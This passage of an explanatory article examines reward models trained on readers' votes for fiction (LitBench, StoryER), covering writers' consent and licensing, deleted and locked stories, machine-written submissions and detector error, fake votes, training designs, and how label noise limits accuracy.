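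Fan fiction also depends on fair use. In 2025, AO3 told fans that exercising fair use rights helps keep the doctrine healthy. Fans who argue for a narrow reading of fair use to stop AI companies could weaken their own protection. But courts wouldn't have to treat a free story about Sherlock Holmes and a commercial language model alike, so writers can defend fair use for fan fiction while opposing it for commercial AI.

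Another argument is that removing a public dataset mostly hurts small researchers, because large AI companies already have huge private collections and don't disclose what is in them. Kalomaze, a Hugging Face user whom Fanlore quotes, compared attacking the dataset to protesting big pharma "by bringing a flamethrower to a clinic". This is a reasonable point about fairness among developers, but it doesn't answer a writer who wants neither large companies nor small researchers to use her work.

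Another defender, hikitoxin, argued that OTW had no right to request takedowns because it doesn't own the stories. OTW had said much the same years earlier, when AO3 told writers in a post about a different site that they own the copyright in whatever they add to the original characters and settings, and that OTW can't send a DMCA notice covering every work on the site. However, this affects only who may send a notice, and hikitoxin conceded that each writer could send one.

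Some datasets avoid republishing stories by listing only where to find them. *Archive of Our Own (AO3) Fanfiction Metadata Archive Dataset*, shared by the Hugging Face user yrtsk, contains the titles, authors, tags and work numbers of about 13 million AO3 works, but not the text. In the documentation, yrtsk argues that US courts treat linking differently from copying, and leaves anyone who downloads the stories responsible for following copyright law and AO3's terms. Publishing a list is easier to defend legally than publishing 12.6 million stories, but a writer who objects to AI training has no reason to prefer it, because developers can still use the list to find her work.

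A project can therefore be lawful and still break a site's rules, or comply with the law and the rules and still use stories against their writers' wishes. For example, a graduate student might slowly download 5,000 public AO3 stories and never republish them. OTW has no policy against this, and the student would have a better fair use argument than someone selling audiobooks, but many of the writers might still refuse if the student asked for permission.

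### LitBench's licenses

Fein and colleagues released the LitBench test set only as Reddit identifiers, acknowledged that the writers keep their copyright, and said they weren't relicensing the stories. For the training set, they used text from *WritingPrompts Preferences*, which they describe as having an MIT license.

The MIT license, originally written for software, lets people copy, change and republish a work. But an uploader can grant those rights only over material they own. If r/WritingPrompts writers own the test stories, they also own the 50,309 training stories, whatever license someone else puts on them. Anyone planning to reuse the training text should treat the MIT label as covering, at most, the uploader's work in compiling it.

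Fein and colleagues asked Reddit before the release what its API terms allowed, but had received no reply when they submitted the paper. The lack of a reply doesn't amount to permission, and anyone who downloads the test stories later needs API access under the terms in force at the time. Permission from Reddit would have settled the question of site rules, but it wouldn't have shown that the writers agreed.

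The AO3 protests aren't good evidence of what r/WritingPrompts writers think, since the two sites have different users and customs. The test set has only 3,543 stories, so researchers could message the writers and ask them. Many would probably never reply, and the researchers would have to decide whether to keep their stories.

### How withdrawals change the data

Identifiers give writers some control, because a story they delete from Reddit disappears from future downloads of the test set. But deleting a story from Reddit doesn't remove it from the copies of the training text on Hugging Face or affect models already trained on it.

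Deletions shrink the test because a pair is usable only if both of its stories remain. If writers delete a share $d$ of the stories at random, the expected share of pairs left is $(1-d)^2$. The table applies this formula to LitBench's 2,480 pairs. The last column gives the range in which random guessing would score about 95 times in 100, treating the pairs as independent.

| Stories deleted | Pairs left | Scores from random guessing |
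|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2,480 | 48.0% to 52.0% |
| 10% | About 2,010 | 47.8% to 52.2% |
| 20% | About 1,590 | 47.5% to 52.5% |
| 50% | About 620 | 46.1% to 53.9% |

Even after losing a fifth of its stories, the test would be nearly as precise. The bigger risk is that some kinds of story may be deleted more often than others. Suppose a test has equal numbers of comic and serious pairs of stories, and a model is right on 85% of the comic pairs and 65% of the serious ones, for an overall accuracy of 75%. If half of the serious pairs disappear, perhaps because their writers want to publish them elsewhere, accuracy rises to 78% although the model hasn't changed.

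Because writers can remove their stories, researchers comparing a new model with an older one should run both on the story pairs that are still available, rather than rely on an accuracy figure published a year earlier. They should also publish the list of identifiers they retrieved. A permanent private copy would make results easier to compare, but it would keep stories that their writers had chosen to remove.

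On AO3, locked works are the larger gap. The site had about 18.5 million works in November 2026, according to Khosla, and gained nearly 2.6 million in 2025, according to CNA's *Fans cheer as AO3, a popular online platform for spinoff stories*. At that rate, it would have had around 14.5 million works in April 2025, and the 12.6 million in the upload would be about 87% of the site. Locked works are probably most of the rest, although this estimate doesn't account for deletions or failed downloads.

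The missing stories are unlikely to be typical. Suppose a fandom has equal numbers of stories by experienced writers and newcomers. Experienced writers lock 40% of theirs because they have heard more about scraping, while newcomers lock 10%. Experienced writers would then account for only 40% of the public stories. A reward model trained on these would learn from less of the experienced writers' work, and matching pairs by length and date wouldn't correct for that.

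Locking also affects the counts of stories that later become public again. If 400 registered users and 600 guests would have read a story, and 10% of each group would have left kudos, the story would get 100 kudos when public but 40 when locked. Kudos per hit would be 10% either way, so that ratio is more reliable here than raw kudos. The 2026 outage similarly limited when people could read stories. Readers had about one day to find a story posted on October 28 before AO3 went down for 17 days, so researchers who match stories by month should leave out those posted just before the outage.

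## AI-written submissions in story communities

Besides losing human stories to locks and deletions, vote data now includes stories written by chatbots. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, anyone has been able to paste a prompt from r/WritingPrompts into a chatbot and post the result a minute later. Readers vote on it alongside the other replies, and its score doesn't show whether a person or a chatbot wrote it.

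A preference pair that includes an AI-written story may compare a person's writing with a model's. If readers recognize chatbot prose and pass over it, a reward model can learn to associate typical chatbot phrasing with losing stories. If they enjoy it, the reward model can learn the opposite. In both cases, it can predict the label without judging the plot or the characters. Xia and colleagues suspected such a shortcut in an early version of StoryReward, but they had added the machine text themselves and knew which stories contained it.

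People ask chatbots for the kind of fiction these sites host. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) classified about half of the fiction prompts in a collection of chatbot conversations as fan fiction, and more than a quarter as sexually explicit. Many of those users probably did not share the results.

### How many pairs a few stories can affect

If a share $m$ of stories is machine-written and pairs form at random, the share of pairs with at least one machine-written story is

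$$1 - (1 - m)^2$$

If $m$, the share of machine-written stories, is 10%, both stories are human-written in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of pairs, and the other 19% contain at least one machine-written story.

| Machine-written stories | Pairs with at least one | One human, one machine | Both machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4.0% | 3.9% | 0.04% |
| 5% | 9.8% | 9.5% | 0.25% |
| 10% | 19% | 18% | 1% |
| 30% | 51% | 42% | 9% |

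Real pairs don't form at random, and the later-winner rule could make the problem worse. A chatbot user can easily post first, and under that rule the first story in a thread can only be the rejected one. In a dataset built from recent threads with this rule, machine-written stories might lose most of their pairs even if readers liked them as much as the others. A minimum vote count has the opposite effect, because it removes any machine-written stories that readers ignored.

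### What the communities allow

Reddit has no site-wide ban on AI-generated content, according to 404 Media's *Reddit's Interesting as Fuck Community Rules That AI-Generated Video Is Not Interesting*. Each subreddit's volunteer moderators set and enforce their own rules on it, so the rules can differ between r/WritingPrompts, r/nosleep and r/HFY. Lloyd, Gosciak and colleagues (*AI Rules*, 2024) collected the rules of more than 300,000 public subreddits to measure how common rules about AI were and how they changed over time. Moderators can change a rule at any time, so a researcher needs the version that applied when each story was posted.

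Royal Road asks authors to disclose AI use with two tags, which the forum user Theresaisnotmenhera quotes in *Update content warnings to include AI usage*. "AI-Assisted" is for stories whose authors used AI to edit or proofread, with at most a negligible amount of generated text. "AI-Generated" is for stories that a tool produced while the author prompted, directed and edited. Scribble Hub, where the discussion took place, rejects stories "created mostly by AI" but allows AI as an aid. One user there took "mostly" to mean more than half, which would allow a story that was half machine-written.

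Archive of Our Own accepts AI-generated fan fiction. Fanlore's *AI generated* quotes the archive's parent organization, which said in May 2023 that such stories are "within our mandate to preserve". Two smaller sites have stricter rules. The Silmarillion Writers' Guild, a Tolkien fan-fiction archive, bans AI-generated fanworks but relies on members to be honest, and Inkitt requires its *AI-Assisted Content Label* on stories in which AI played a key role.

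Writers who disclose that they used AI can attract hostility. On Scribble Hub, one user argued that nobody sensible would choose a label that invites a "witch hunt", and others described Royal Road readers accusing writers who hadn't used AI. Fansplaining's *Heated Rivalry is at the Center of Fanfic’s AI Reckoning* describes similar conflicts in fan fiction, where readers run stories through detectors. AI tags are useful for finding some machine-written stories, but a researcher can't assume that people wrote all the untagged ones. A ban creates a different bias, because the machine-written stories that remain are the ones moderators couldn't recognize.

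### Estimates for Reddit

The most detailed study of Reddit is *Machines in the Crowd* (La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli, 2025), which analyzed 9 million comments and 2.1 million posts written in 51 subreddits between 2022 and 2024, all at least 250 tokens long. It used a detector called Fast-DetectGPT, which compares the probability a small language model assigns to a text with the probabilities it assigns to altered versions of that text. The study counted a text as machine-written only if the detector gave at least a 99% probability that it was.

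On this strict test, machine-written text was marginal overall, with peaks of up to about 9% in some communities in some months. Lowering the threshold to 95% doubled the estimate. The detector may also miss a lot of machine-written text. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) found that, in Reddit comments, Fast-DetectGPT could reliably detect text from only one language model, GPT-4o.

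None of the 51 subreddits is a fiction forum. The highest peak in flagged comments, 8.46%, was on r/teenagers, where the detector was already flagging text before ChatGPT existed. La Cava and colleagues attribute the early cases to older text generators, because the comments were repetitive and lacked punctuation. Teenagers can also write that way themselves, so some of these may be false positives.

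More recent figures come from Pangram, a company that sells an AI detector. The Decoder's *LinkedIn is the undisputed king of long-form AI slop* reports that, from April to June 2026, Pangram classified 3% of Reddit texts of 50 to 250 words as fully AI-generated, and 13% of longer ones. According to PPC Land's *LinkedIn carries 62% of flagged AI content, Pangram data shows*, the sample covered about a million posts across five platforms and came from users of Pangram's browser extension who agreed to share their data. The sample therefore includes only posts that those users saw.

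Stories on r/WritingPrompts are mostly long, which suggests an AI-written share nearer 13%, but they are also replies, and Pangram classified 98% of Reddit replies as human-written. Most replies are probably short, so the AI-written share of story-length replies could be well above 2%. Stories on r/nosleep and r/HFY are long standalone posts, the type in which Pangram found the most AI text.

### How false positives distort a low estimate

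Suppose 200 of 10,000 stories, or 2%, are machine-written. A detector catches 90% of them, or 180, and wrongly flags 3% of the 9,800 human stories, or 294. It flags 474 stories in all, 62% of them written by people. A researcher who counted every flagged story as machine-written would report a share of 4.7%, more than double the true one.

If the error rates are known, the Rogan-Gladen correction recovers the true share:

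$$\text{true share} = \frac{\text{flagged share} - \text{false positive rate}}{\text{detection rate} - \text{false positive rate}}$$

If a detector flags 4.74% of stories, catches 90% of the AI-written ones and wrongly flags 3% of the human-written ones, the estimated share of AI-written stories is (4.74 − 3)/(90 − 3), or 2%. If the researcher assumed a false positive rate of 2% instead, the estimate would be 3.1%, and at 4% it would be 0.9%. An error of one percentage point in that rate matters much less when the true share of AI-written stories is 40%.

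The only figures for a large fiction forum show why the false positive rate matters. Originality.ai, another company that sells a detector, published *174% Increase in AI Content in Popular Writing Subreddits* about r/nosleep, without giving a sample size. Its detector flagged 4.2% of stories from 2020 and 2.7% from 2021, when few people had access to a model that could write a convincing horror story, so most of those flags were probably false positives. It flagged 15.1% of stories from 2023 and 41.4% from early 2024. The 174% in the title is the increase between those last two figures, although the company says it had little data for 2024.

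The reported year-to-year increases also imply that the detector flagged 8% or 9% of stories from 2022 as machine-written, though almost all of them predate ChatGPT. If the detector catches 90% of machine-written stories, their share in 2023 would be about 13% after correcting for false positives at the 2020 rate, but only about 8% at the 2022 rate. Machine-written stories probably became more common on r/nosleep, but these numbers are too uncertain for a precise estimate.

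Pangram seems more accurate. Columbia Journalism Review's *Pangram Dreams of a Slop-Free Future* cites a 2025 University of Chicago study that found almost no errors on medium-length and long passages. The company claims one false positive in 10,000, according to *The Pope’s Warnings About AI Were AI-Generated, a Detection Tool Claims*. Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026) used the Open Pangram detector on 490,000 web pages and found significant signs of AI in about 1% of the .com pages from 2021 and 2022. That is a hundred times the false positive rate the company claims, although Open Pangram may differ from the commercial product and Pew also counted AI editing. None of these tests used amateur fiction.

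Text from before ChatGPT is good for measuring AI detectors' false positives. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) ran six detectors on 30 web crawls that predate capable language models, and estimated error rates separately by language and text length. Researchers could do the same with old stories from a single forum.

False positives may also affect some groups of writers more than others. In *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), an old detector flagged 1.9% of posts by Reddit users who were probably autistic and 1.5% of posts by others. The gap is small, but deleting flagged stories would remove a slightly larger share of one group's work.

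### Whether readers vote differently

La Cava and colleagues compared vote scores for machine-written and human comments from the same subreddit and month. They found a consistent difference in 26 of 102 comparisons, and the machine-written comments scored higher in 25 of those. The typical gap was moderate. On r/relationship_advice, the gap was equivalent to a machine-written comment outscoring a human one 64% of the time, assuming no ties.

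This isn't strong evidence that readers prefer machine writing. The machine-written comments were longer, and the researchers didn't match comments by length, topic or the author's popularity. Seven of the cases came from r/teenagers, in a period that began in April 2022, so some of that text can't have come from ChatGPT.

The results for standalone posts were more mixed. Machine-written posts did worse in eight of the fourteen subreddit-quarters with a clear difference and better in six. They did worse on r/writing, where people discuss the craft, and on r/tifu, where people tell stories about their own mistakes. But they did better on r/AITAH, where users also describe events from their own lives and ask for a verdict. If fiction forums vary as much, a reward model trained on one forum could learn to give machine style lower scores, while a model trained on another could learn to give it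 higher scores.

The r/nosleep figures suggest that voters there weren't rejecting machine-written stories in early 2024. The detector flagged 43% of the month's top stories and 42% of the week's, close to the 41% it flagged among that year's stories overall. But it also flagged 30% of the all-time top stories, many of which presumably predate ChatGPT, so it may be misclassifying popular human-written horror as machine-written.

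Neither source separates stories with disclosed AI use from those with undisclosed AI use. Participants in *Fanfiction in the Age of AI* (2025) stressed transparency and worried about authenticity, which suggests that an AI label would reduce a story's votes, but people's attitudes don't always predict how they vote. In *IFComp 2026 Rule Update*, a discussion of a reader-judged interactive fiction contest, one user recalls an entry that showed signs of AI, had no disclosure and "just didn't do very well". The entry might have done equally badly if a person had written it.

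A fair test of how an AI label affects votes would show the same AI-written story to two random groups of readers, label it as AI for only one group, and compare the share of each group that upvotes it. Repeating the test with human-written stories would show how much a false accusation reduces upvotes. Comparing tagged and untagged serials on Royal Road would be easier but less convincing, since writers who disclose AI use probably differ from those who don't.

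### Automated comments and votes

Automated spam can also distort the data, even when people wrote both of the stories being compared. *Ao3 fanfic spam comments ai writing* describes spam comments about AI writing on Archive of Our Own, which didn't seem aimed at any particular fandom. Such spam would inflate the scores in a dataset that measured popularity by comment counts, and would add false complaints to one that used the text of comments to explain votes.

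Fake votes do more damage than AI-written submissions because they change the label directly. Suppose two human stories on r/WritingPrompts have 10 upvotes each. Four fake upvotes for the one posted later would make the score 14 to 10, which is enough for LitBench to record a preference. StoryER's method is harder to manipulate because a winner needs at least 50 votes.

A detector that analyzes only a story's text can't find fake votes, because the signs of them appear in the timing of votes, which public datasets usually leave out. One example is the surge of guest kudos on Archive of Our Own in 2021.

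### LitBench's test stories

LitBench's training stories all predate 2023, so only those from the last month came after ChatGPT's release. Models trained on them had little chance to learn how readers react to chatbot prose. The test stories are all from after January 2, 2023, about five weeks after the release. La Cava and colleagues found the highest concentration of machine-written comments in the months just after the release, so even the earliest test stories may be machine-written.

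Fein and colleagues describe the stories in LitBench as human-written, but none of their filters checks for AI-written text. Nobody else seems to have published such a check.

Machine-written stories in the test set affect the models' measured accuracy but not what they learned. Suppose a model is right on 80% of pairs in which both stories are human-written and 60% of all other pairs. If 10% of the test stories are machine-written and the stories are paired at random, its overall accuracy will be about 76%.

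Machine-written stories could also affect the comparison between models. The best vote-trained model scored 78% and the best off-the-shelf judge 73%. If the two were equally accurate on pairs of human-written stories, the whole gap would have to come from pairs with at least one machine-written story. If 10% of stories were machine-written, about 19% of pairs would include one, and the vote-trained model would need a 26-point lead on those pairs (5 divided by 0.19). If 2% were machine-written, it would need a 126-point lead, which is impossible. Contamination is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap unless machine-written stories were common.

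LitBench's training set would be a good control for estimating how many of its test stories are machine-written. A researcher could run one detector on both sets, which have similar story lengths, and treat the share flagged in the training set as the false positive rate. If the detector flagged 1% of the training stories and 4% of the test stories, and caught 90% of machine-written text, about 3.4% of the test stories would be machine-written, or around 120 of the 3,543.

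### Choosing a remedy

The best way to keep AI-written stories out of training data is to use only stories posted before ChatGPT's release. This excludes nearly all machine-written text without relying on a detector. The main drawback is that the votes reflect the tastes of an earlier audience and become more dated every year.

A cut-off date works less well for test data because language models are more likely to have seen older stories during training. Fein and colleagues chose recent test stories partly to avoid this. Moving the test back to 2022 would keep out AI-written stories but raise the chance that the models had already seen the test stories.

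For tests, a researcher could make a reasonable compromise by keeping recent stories only from accounts that were already posting fiction before ChatGPT. This lowers the risk of including machine-written stories but doesn't remove it, because some established writers will have started using chatbots since then. It also excludes every newcomer. Excluding suspicious accounts is more wasteful. La Cava and colleagues traced all the machine-written comments they detected to about 2% of active users, but after the first wave only around a fifth of those users' comments were machine-written, so excluding the accounts would discard roughly four human comments for each machine-written one.

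Detectors are more useful for checking a result than for cleaning a dataset. With the error rates in the earlier example, deleting every flagged story would remove more human stories than machine-written ones. It's better to report accuracy both on all pairs and without the flagged stories. If the two figures are close, the detector's mistakes have little effect on the result. Watermarks may eventually make detection easier, since Anthropic's Claude now adds one to its text, according to Columbia Journalism Review. But they can't identify stories generated before watermarking began or with models that don't use it.

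## Training a reward model on votes and testing it on held-out votes

After choosing the pairs, researchers decide what the model takes as input and what it outputs. Some models score one story at a time, while others compare both stories in a pair and pick the better one, sometimes with an explanation.

### Scoring one story at a time

Chen and colleagues built StoryER's model in 2022 from Longformer-Encoder-Decoder, a language model designed for long documents. The encoder, the half that reads text, turned each story into a list of numbers, and a small added layer turned that list into a score between 0 and 1. They trained it with a margin ranking loss. With $s_c$ as the score of the chosen story and $s_r$ as that of the rejected one,

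$$\text{loss} = \max(0,\; s_r - s_c + 0.3)$$

If the chosen story scores 0.6 and the rejected one 0.5, the loss is 0.2. Once the chosen story leads by 0.3, the loss is zero and the pair stops affecting the model. The Bradley-Terry loss also shrinks as the lead grows, but it never reaches zero.

The encoder also predicted which of StoryER's ten aspects, such as the ending or the characters, a paid reviewer would rate, and how highly. The decoder, which generates text, produced a comment on each aspect. Training reduced the sum of the losses from all these tasks, so the reviewers' opinions also shaped the part of the model that produced the score.

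Adding aspect ratings and comments to the ranking loss raised accuracy on StoryER's test pairs slightly, from 71.1% to 73.9%. Adding only the aspect ratings gave 72.0%, and adding only the comments gave 72.2%. About one percentage point of the 73.9% came from 17,849 readers' comments on Reddit, which other models had sorted by aspect and rated for tone.

Fein and colleagues used a simpler design for LitBench that needs only the votes. They trained Bradley-Terry models by fine-tuning all the weights of existing language models such as Llama. On eight GPUs, training took about three hours for a model with one billion parameters and up to a day for one with eight billion.

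Both designs score each story separately, so the order of the two stories can't influence the result. The scores can also be reused, so ranking ten stories takes ten readings, whereas a model that compares two stories at a time would need 45 comparisons to cover every pair.

### Choosing between two stories

A generative reward model reads both stories, labeled A and B, and outputs the letter of the one it predicts readers preferred. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct letter. Training changes the language model's own weights, with no separate scoring layer. Because the model reads both stories together, it can compare them directly, for example when both use the same twist and one prepares for it better.

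When a model compares two stories, its verdict can depend on which comes first. Fein and colleagues randomly labeled the chosen story A or B, which keeps the model from learning that one letter usually wins. But the model may still change its answer when the order changes. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained a judge on both orders of every pair, so 21,000 pairs became 42,000 examples.

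Fein and colleagues tested the off-the-shelf judges, which need no training, on each pair in both orders and averaged the accuracy. An average can hide a lot of inconsistency. A judge would score 73% if it were right in both orders on 55% of pairs, wrong in both on 9%, and changed its answer with the order on the other 36%.

A generative model can also write out its reasoning before it gives a letter. To train this version, Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1, a much larger OpenAI model, write explanations. They then trained the smaller models to reproduce an explanation followed by a verdict.

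### Results and their test sets

| Model | Trained on story votes | Test pairs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| StoryER's model | Yes | StoryER, 22,887 | 73.9% |
| Bradley-Terry, Llama 8B | Yes | LitBench, 2,480 | 78% |
| Generative, no reasoning | Yes | LitBench, 2,480 | 78% |
| Generative, copied reasoning | Yes | LitBench, 2,480 | 72% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | No | LitBench, 2,480 | 73.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | No | LitBench, 2,480 | 71.0% |
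| GPT-4.1 | No | LitBench, 2,480 | 70.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | No | LitBench, 2,480 | 65.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | No | LitBench, 2,480 | 59.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | LitBench, 2,480 | 58.1% |
| Raychev and colleagues' 32B judge | Yes | Part of LitBench's training set, 1,000 | 79% |

The LitBench test provides the clearest evidence that training on votes helps. A Llama model with eight billion parameters scored 58.1% without training on votes, within the 56% to 60% range that Fein and colleagues report for small open models. A Llama of the same size trained on votes scored 78%. It also beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best off-the-shelf judge, by about five points, a gap too large to be due to chance on a test of 2,480 pairs.

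The off-the-shelf models' scores also depend on the prompt. Fein and colleagues wrote several prompts, some asking which story was better written and others asking which would get more upvotes on Reddit. They tested the prompts on 500 training pairs and kept the most accurate one for each model family. They don't report which prompts they kept, so Claude's 73% could come from judging which story was better written or from predicting which would get more upvotes.

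StoryER's 73.9% and LitBench's 78% are not comparable. StoryER's pairs match popular stories with unpopular ones, which should make them easier than LitBench's, where both stories had found some readers and the winner couldn't be guessed from length. StoryER's model is also much older. Choosing the story whose wording was harder for a general language model to predict scored 61.8% on StoryER's test, so some of those pairs need little literary judgment.

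Raychev and colleagues' 79% doesn't show an improvement over LitBench's 78% either. They trained their judge, built on Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, on 21,000 pairs from LitBench's training set and tested it on the first 1,000 pairs from the same file. All those stories predate 2023, so they are more likely to be in Qwen3's own training data. Stories in that file appear in 1.7 pairs on average, and the paper doesn't describe keeping all of a prompt's stories on one side of the split, so some test stories may have appeared in training. Even without these problems, a score of 79% on 1,000 pairs has a margin of error of about 2.5 points. Raychev and colleagues warn that the two results are not a matched comparison.

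*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* reports 0.79 for its text-trained model, but the stories ranked may answer different prompts, so this isn't the share of same-prompt pairs the model ranked correctly. In a test with stories that answered the same prompt, the text-trained model picked the community's favorite 6.1 percentage points more often than the model that used written criteria. When the two models picked different stories, the text-trained model picked the favorite 1.5 times as often as the other.

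Xia and colleagues report that GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, was the best existing judge on their test, StoryRMB, scoring 66.3%. One reward model averaged only 21.3%, far below the 50% that guessing would get on pairs, so the test probably offers more than two choices, and 66.3% could be a stronger result than it looks.

### Scores for newer models

LitBench tested off-the-shelf judges from early 2025 or before, so the claim that a small vote-trained model beats the best general model is more than a year old. Nobody seems to have published LitBench scores for the leading commercial models of 2026. LitBench found that off-the-shelf judges generally improved with size and described the top ones as already approaching the trained models, so a 2026 model could plausibly have closed the gap.

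A high score from a new model would be hard to interpret, though. Fein and colleagues chose recent test stories to reduce the chance that models had been trained on them, but a model trained in 2026 may well have seen these stories in its training data, possibly with their vote counts. A fair comparison would need stories posted after the model's training data ends.

*EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent scores, which are for open models. The six general reward models it tested on LitBench scored between 57.4% and 69.8%. UltraRM-13B scored highest on LitBench but had the lowest average across the study's seven tests, which also covered general helpfulness. UniRRM-14B had the highest average but scored only 63.1% on LitBench. How well a model judges a chatbot's answers is evidently a poor guide to how well it predicts votes on stories.

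Li and colleagues also trained their own judges on 60,000 pairs, combining some of LitBench's training data with pairs on mathematics, code, safety and other subjects. The best judge scored 69.6%, more than eight points below the models that Fein and colleagues trained only on stories. The two studies used different models and methods, but the result gives no reason to expect that a general mixture can replace a large set of story pairs.

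### Does reasoning help?

Fein and colleagues concluded that reasoning makes a judge of fiction less accurate, because their generative model fell from 78% to 72% when it wrote an explanation first. They suggest that step-by-step reasoning adds "textual noise" to judgments of stories. Raychev and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. They tried several ways of teaching a Qwen3 model with four billion parameters to reason before giving its verdict:

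| Training method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 60.0% |
| Learning from its own successful reasoning (STaR) | 60.7% |
| Copying the reasoning of Qwen3-32B | 64.7% |
| Reinforcement learning | 83.2% |

In the last method, the model wrote eight attempts for each pair. Attempts that ended in the correct verdict earned a reward, and the GRPO algorithm made similar attempts more likely. The model had no example to copy, so it could adopt any reasoning that led to correct verdicts.

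Raychev and colleagues also added a bonus to the reward when the model was right in both story orders, but it had almost no effect. GRPO rescales rewards within each group of attempts, so rewards of 2, 2, 0 and 0 give the same training signal as 1, 1, 0 and 0. A developer who wants a judge to be consistent across both orders would need to reward it differently.

The two studies agree more than their headlines suggest, because in both, a model that copied another model's reasoning did better than an untrained one but worse than the best alternative. In Fein and colleagues' study, this kind of model reached 72% accuracy, which is lower than a trained model that answers directly but far above the roughly 60% of small untrained judges. The gap between the two kinds of trained model also narrowed with size, since larger reasoning models reached 74% while the accuracy of models that answered directly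 barely changed.

Training a model on GPT-4.1's explanations may also pass on GPT-4.1's limits. GPT-4.1 scored 70.2% as a judge, close to the 72% scored by the models trained on its explanations. The paper doesn't make clear whether GPT-4.1 was told which story had won before it wrote the explanations. If it was, the explanations justify a known result, which makes them poor training data for a model that has to work out the winner itself.

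The 83.2% and 78% figures are not comparable, because Raychev and colleagues measured the 4B model against their 32B judge's verdicts instead of the votes. Those verdicts are easier to predict because each one depends only on the prompt and the two stories, whereas the votes also depend on who visited the page that day.

The 32B judge itself agrees with the votes on only 79% of the same test pairs. If the 4B model's disagreements with that judge had nothing to do with the judge's own errors, its accuracy on the votes would be

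$$0.832 \times 0.79 + 0.168 \times 0.21 \approx 0.69$$

The true figure is probably higher, because both models are likely to make mistakes on the same close pairs, but in principle it could be anywhere from 62% to 96%. Raychev and colleagues could have calculated it, since they had both sets of labels for these pairs, but the paper reports only agreement with the 32B judge.

Reasoning models also beat direct-answer models of the same size on the 32B judge's labels. However, the reasoning models were trained with reinforcement learning, while the direct-answer models were trained to imitate the correct letter. As the paper notes, either the reasoning or the training method could explain the difference.

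Li and colleagues come closest to testing on real votes. Their judges all wrote a critique before choosing, and the table shows the judges' accuracy on LitBench.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.8% | 67.0% |
| Copying human critiques | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| Reinforcement learning, rewarding the verdict | 63.3% | 66.7% |
| Reinforcement learning, rewarding verdict and critique | 65.7% | 69.6% |

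Copying critiques lowered accuracy here too, although the critiques came from a general dataset and not from story readers. Rewarding correct verdicts changed the scores by less than a point, too little to distinguish from chance on 2,480 pairs, whereas Raychev and colleagues saw a gain of more than 20 points. The two results don't directly contradict each other, because they trained their judge only on stories with consistent labels, while stories made up just part of Li and colleagues' data.

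For the last row, a second model, trained on people's critiques, listed what a good critique of each pair should cover. A judge that reached the right verdict received a larger reward if its critique covered those things correctly. Li and colleagues argue that a judge choosing between two options can easily be right for bad reasons, and that rewarding the verdict alone reinforces those reasons. StoryER's gain from reviewers' comments is consistent with this argument, but the improvements in both studies are only about three points.

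The evidence for predicting votes is currently stronger for models that answer directly than for models that reason first. To settle the dispute, someone would have to use reinforcement learning to train two versions of the same model on LitBench's votes, one that reasons before answering and one that doesn't, and test both on LitBench's held-out pairs.

### How noise limits accuracy

A model that scores 78% disagrees with the votes on 22% of pairs. Some of these disagreements are the model's mistakes, but in others the story with more votes may be the one most readers would like less.

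Suppose the vote label matches readers' true preference in a share $c$ of pairs, and the model picks the truly preferred story with probability $a$. If their errors are independent, the model's measured accuracy is

$$ac + (1-a)(1-c)$$

The second term covers the pairs where the model and the label are both wrong and therefore agree. Working backward from the LitBench scores gives the accuracy each model would have against perfect labels.

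| Correct labels | Model that scores 78% | Judge that scores 73% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 78% | 73% |
| 95% | 81% | 76% |
| 90% | 85% | 79% |
| 85% | 90% | 83% |
| 80% | 97% | 88% |

If one label in five were wrong, the trained model would be almost perfect, leaving little room for improvement on this test. Better models could still improve a lot if nearly all the labels were right. Wrong labels also shrink the measured gap between the models. With one label in five wrong, the five-point gap would be more than eight points against perfect labels.

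Nobody has measured $c$ for LitBench, but vote counts give a rough idea for the closest pairs. The narrowest result LitBench accepts is 14 votes to 10. If a second crowd's votes varied only by chance around averages of 14 and 10, the result would reverse about 18% of the time and tie about 6%. The real reversal rate is probably higher, because herding makes votes more erratic and the winner of a close contest has often had some luck. A result of 60 to 10 would almost never reverse by chance.

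Measuring accuracy at different vote gaps would help explain a model's errors. If a model were right on 60% of the pairs with the smallest gaps and 95% of those with the largest, noisy labels would probably explain many of its errors. Accuracy of 78% at every gap would mean the model was missing something readers care about. Fein and colleagues don't break down accuracy this way, but anyone with their models and the vote scores could.

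The models' similar scores are weak evidence that they are near the limit of accuracy. The Bradley-Terry and generative designs both reach 78%, and a judge with 32 billion parameters reached only 79% on its own split. But all three learned from LitBench's training pairs, so the limit could come from the size of that dataset or from what its filters exclude, rather than from the labels.

Some label errors don't reduce accuracy. A model can't predict random noise, such as which readers happened to visit, but it can learn a consistent bias, such as any habit of late posters that LitBench's timing rule favors. Its accuracy could then exceed the share of labels that match readers' preferences, so part of the 78% may come from learning bias rather than what readers like.

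### Whether people could do better

Fein and colleagues call their accuracy figures "human agreement", but the test compares models' choices with vote labels. No published study seems to have asked people to judge LitBench's human-written pairs. Fein and colleagues recruited 46 readers, but for a separate experiment with machine-written stories. Without a human score on the same pairs, it is hard to know whether 78% is impressive.

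StoryER came closer, finding that paid readers rated high-voted r/WritingPrompts stories above low-voted ones. However, as with the scary stories, Chen and colleagues kept only the stories on which readers disagreed least, and they don't report how often the higher-voted story in a pair also got the better rating.

A useful study would give several hundred LitBench pairs to new readers, who would read both stories in full without seeing the votes. It should report both individual and group results, because votes come from a crowd. If each reader independently had a 65% chance of agreeing with the vote label on every pair, a majority of 11 readers would agree with it 85% of the time. A model with 78% accuracy would then match the label more often than a single reader but less often than the group.

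## Agreement with paid readers and literary experts

A model that picks the higher-voted story in 78% of pairs predicts one forum's votes well, but careful readers might not agree with its choices. Researchers can check this by comparing careful readers' judgments first with the votes and then with the choices of vote-trained models. The two comparisons can give different results because a model can avoid some of the chance effects in the votes but adds mistakes of its own.

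### Paid readers of r/WritingPrompts stories
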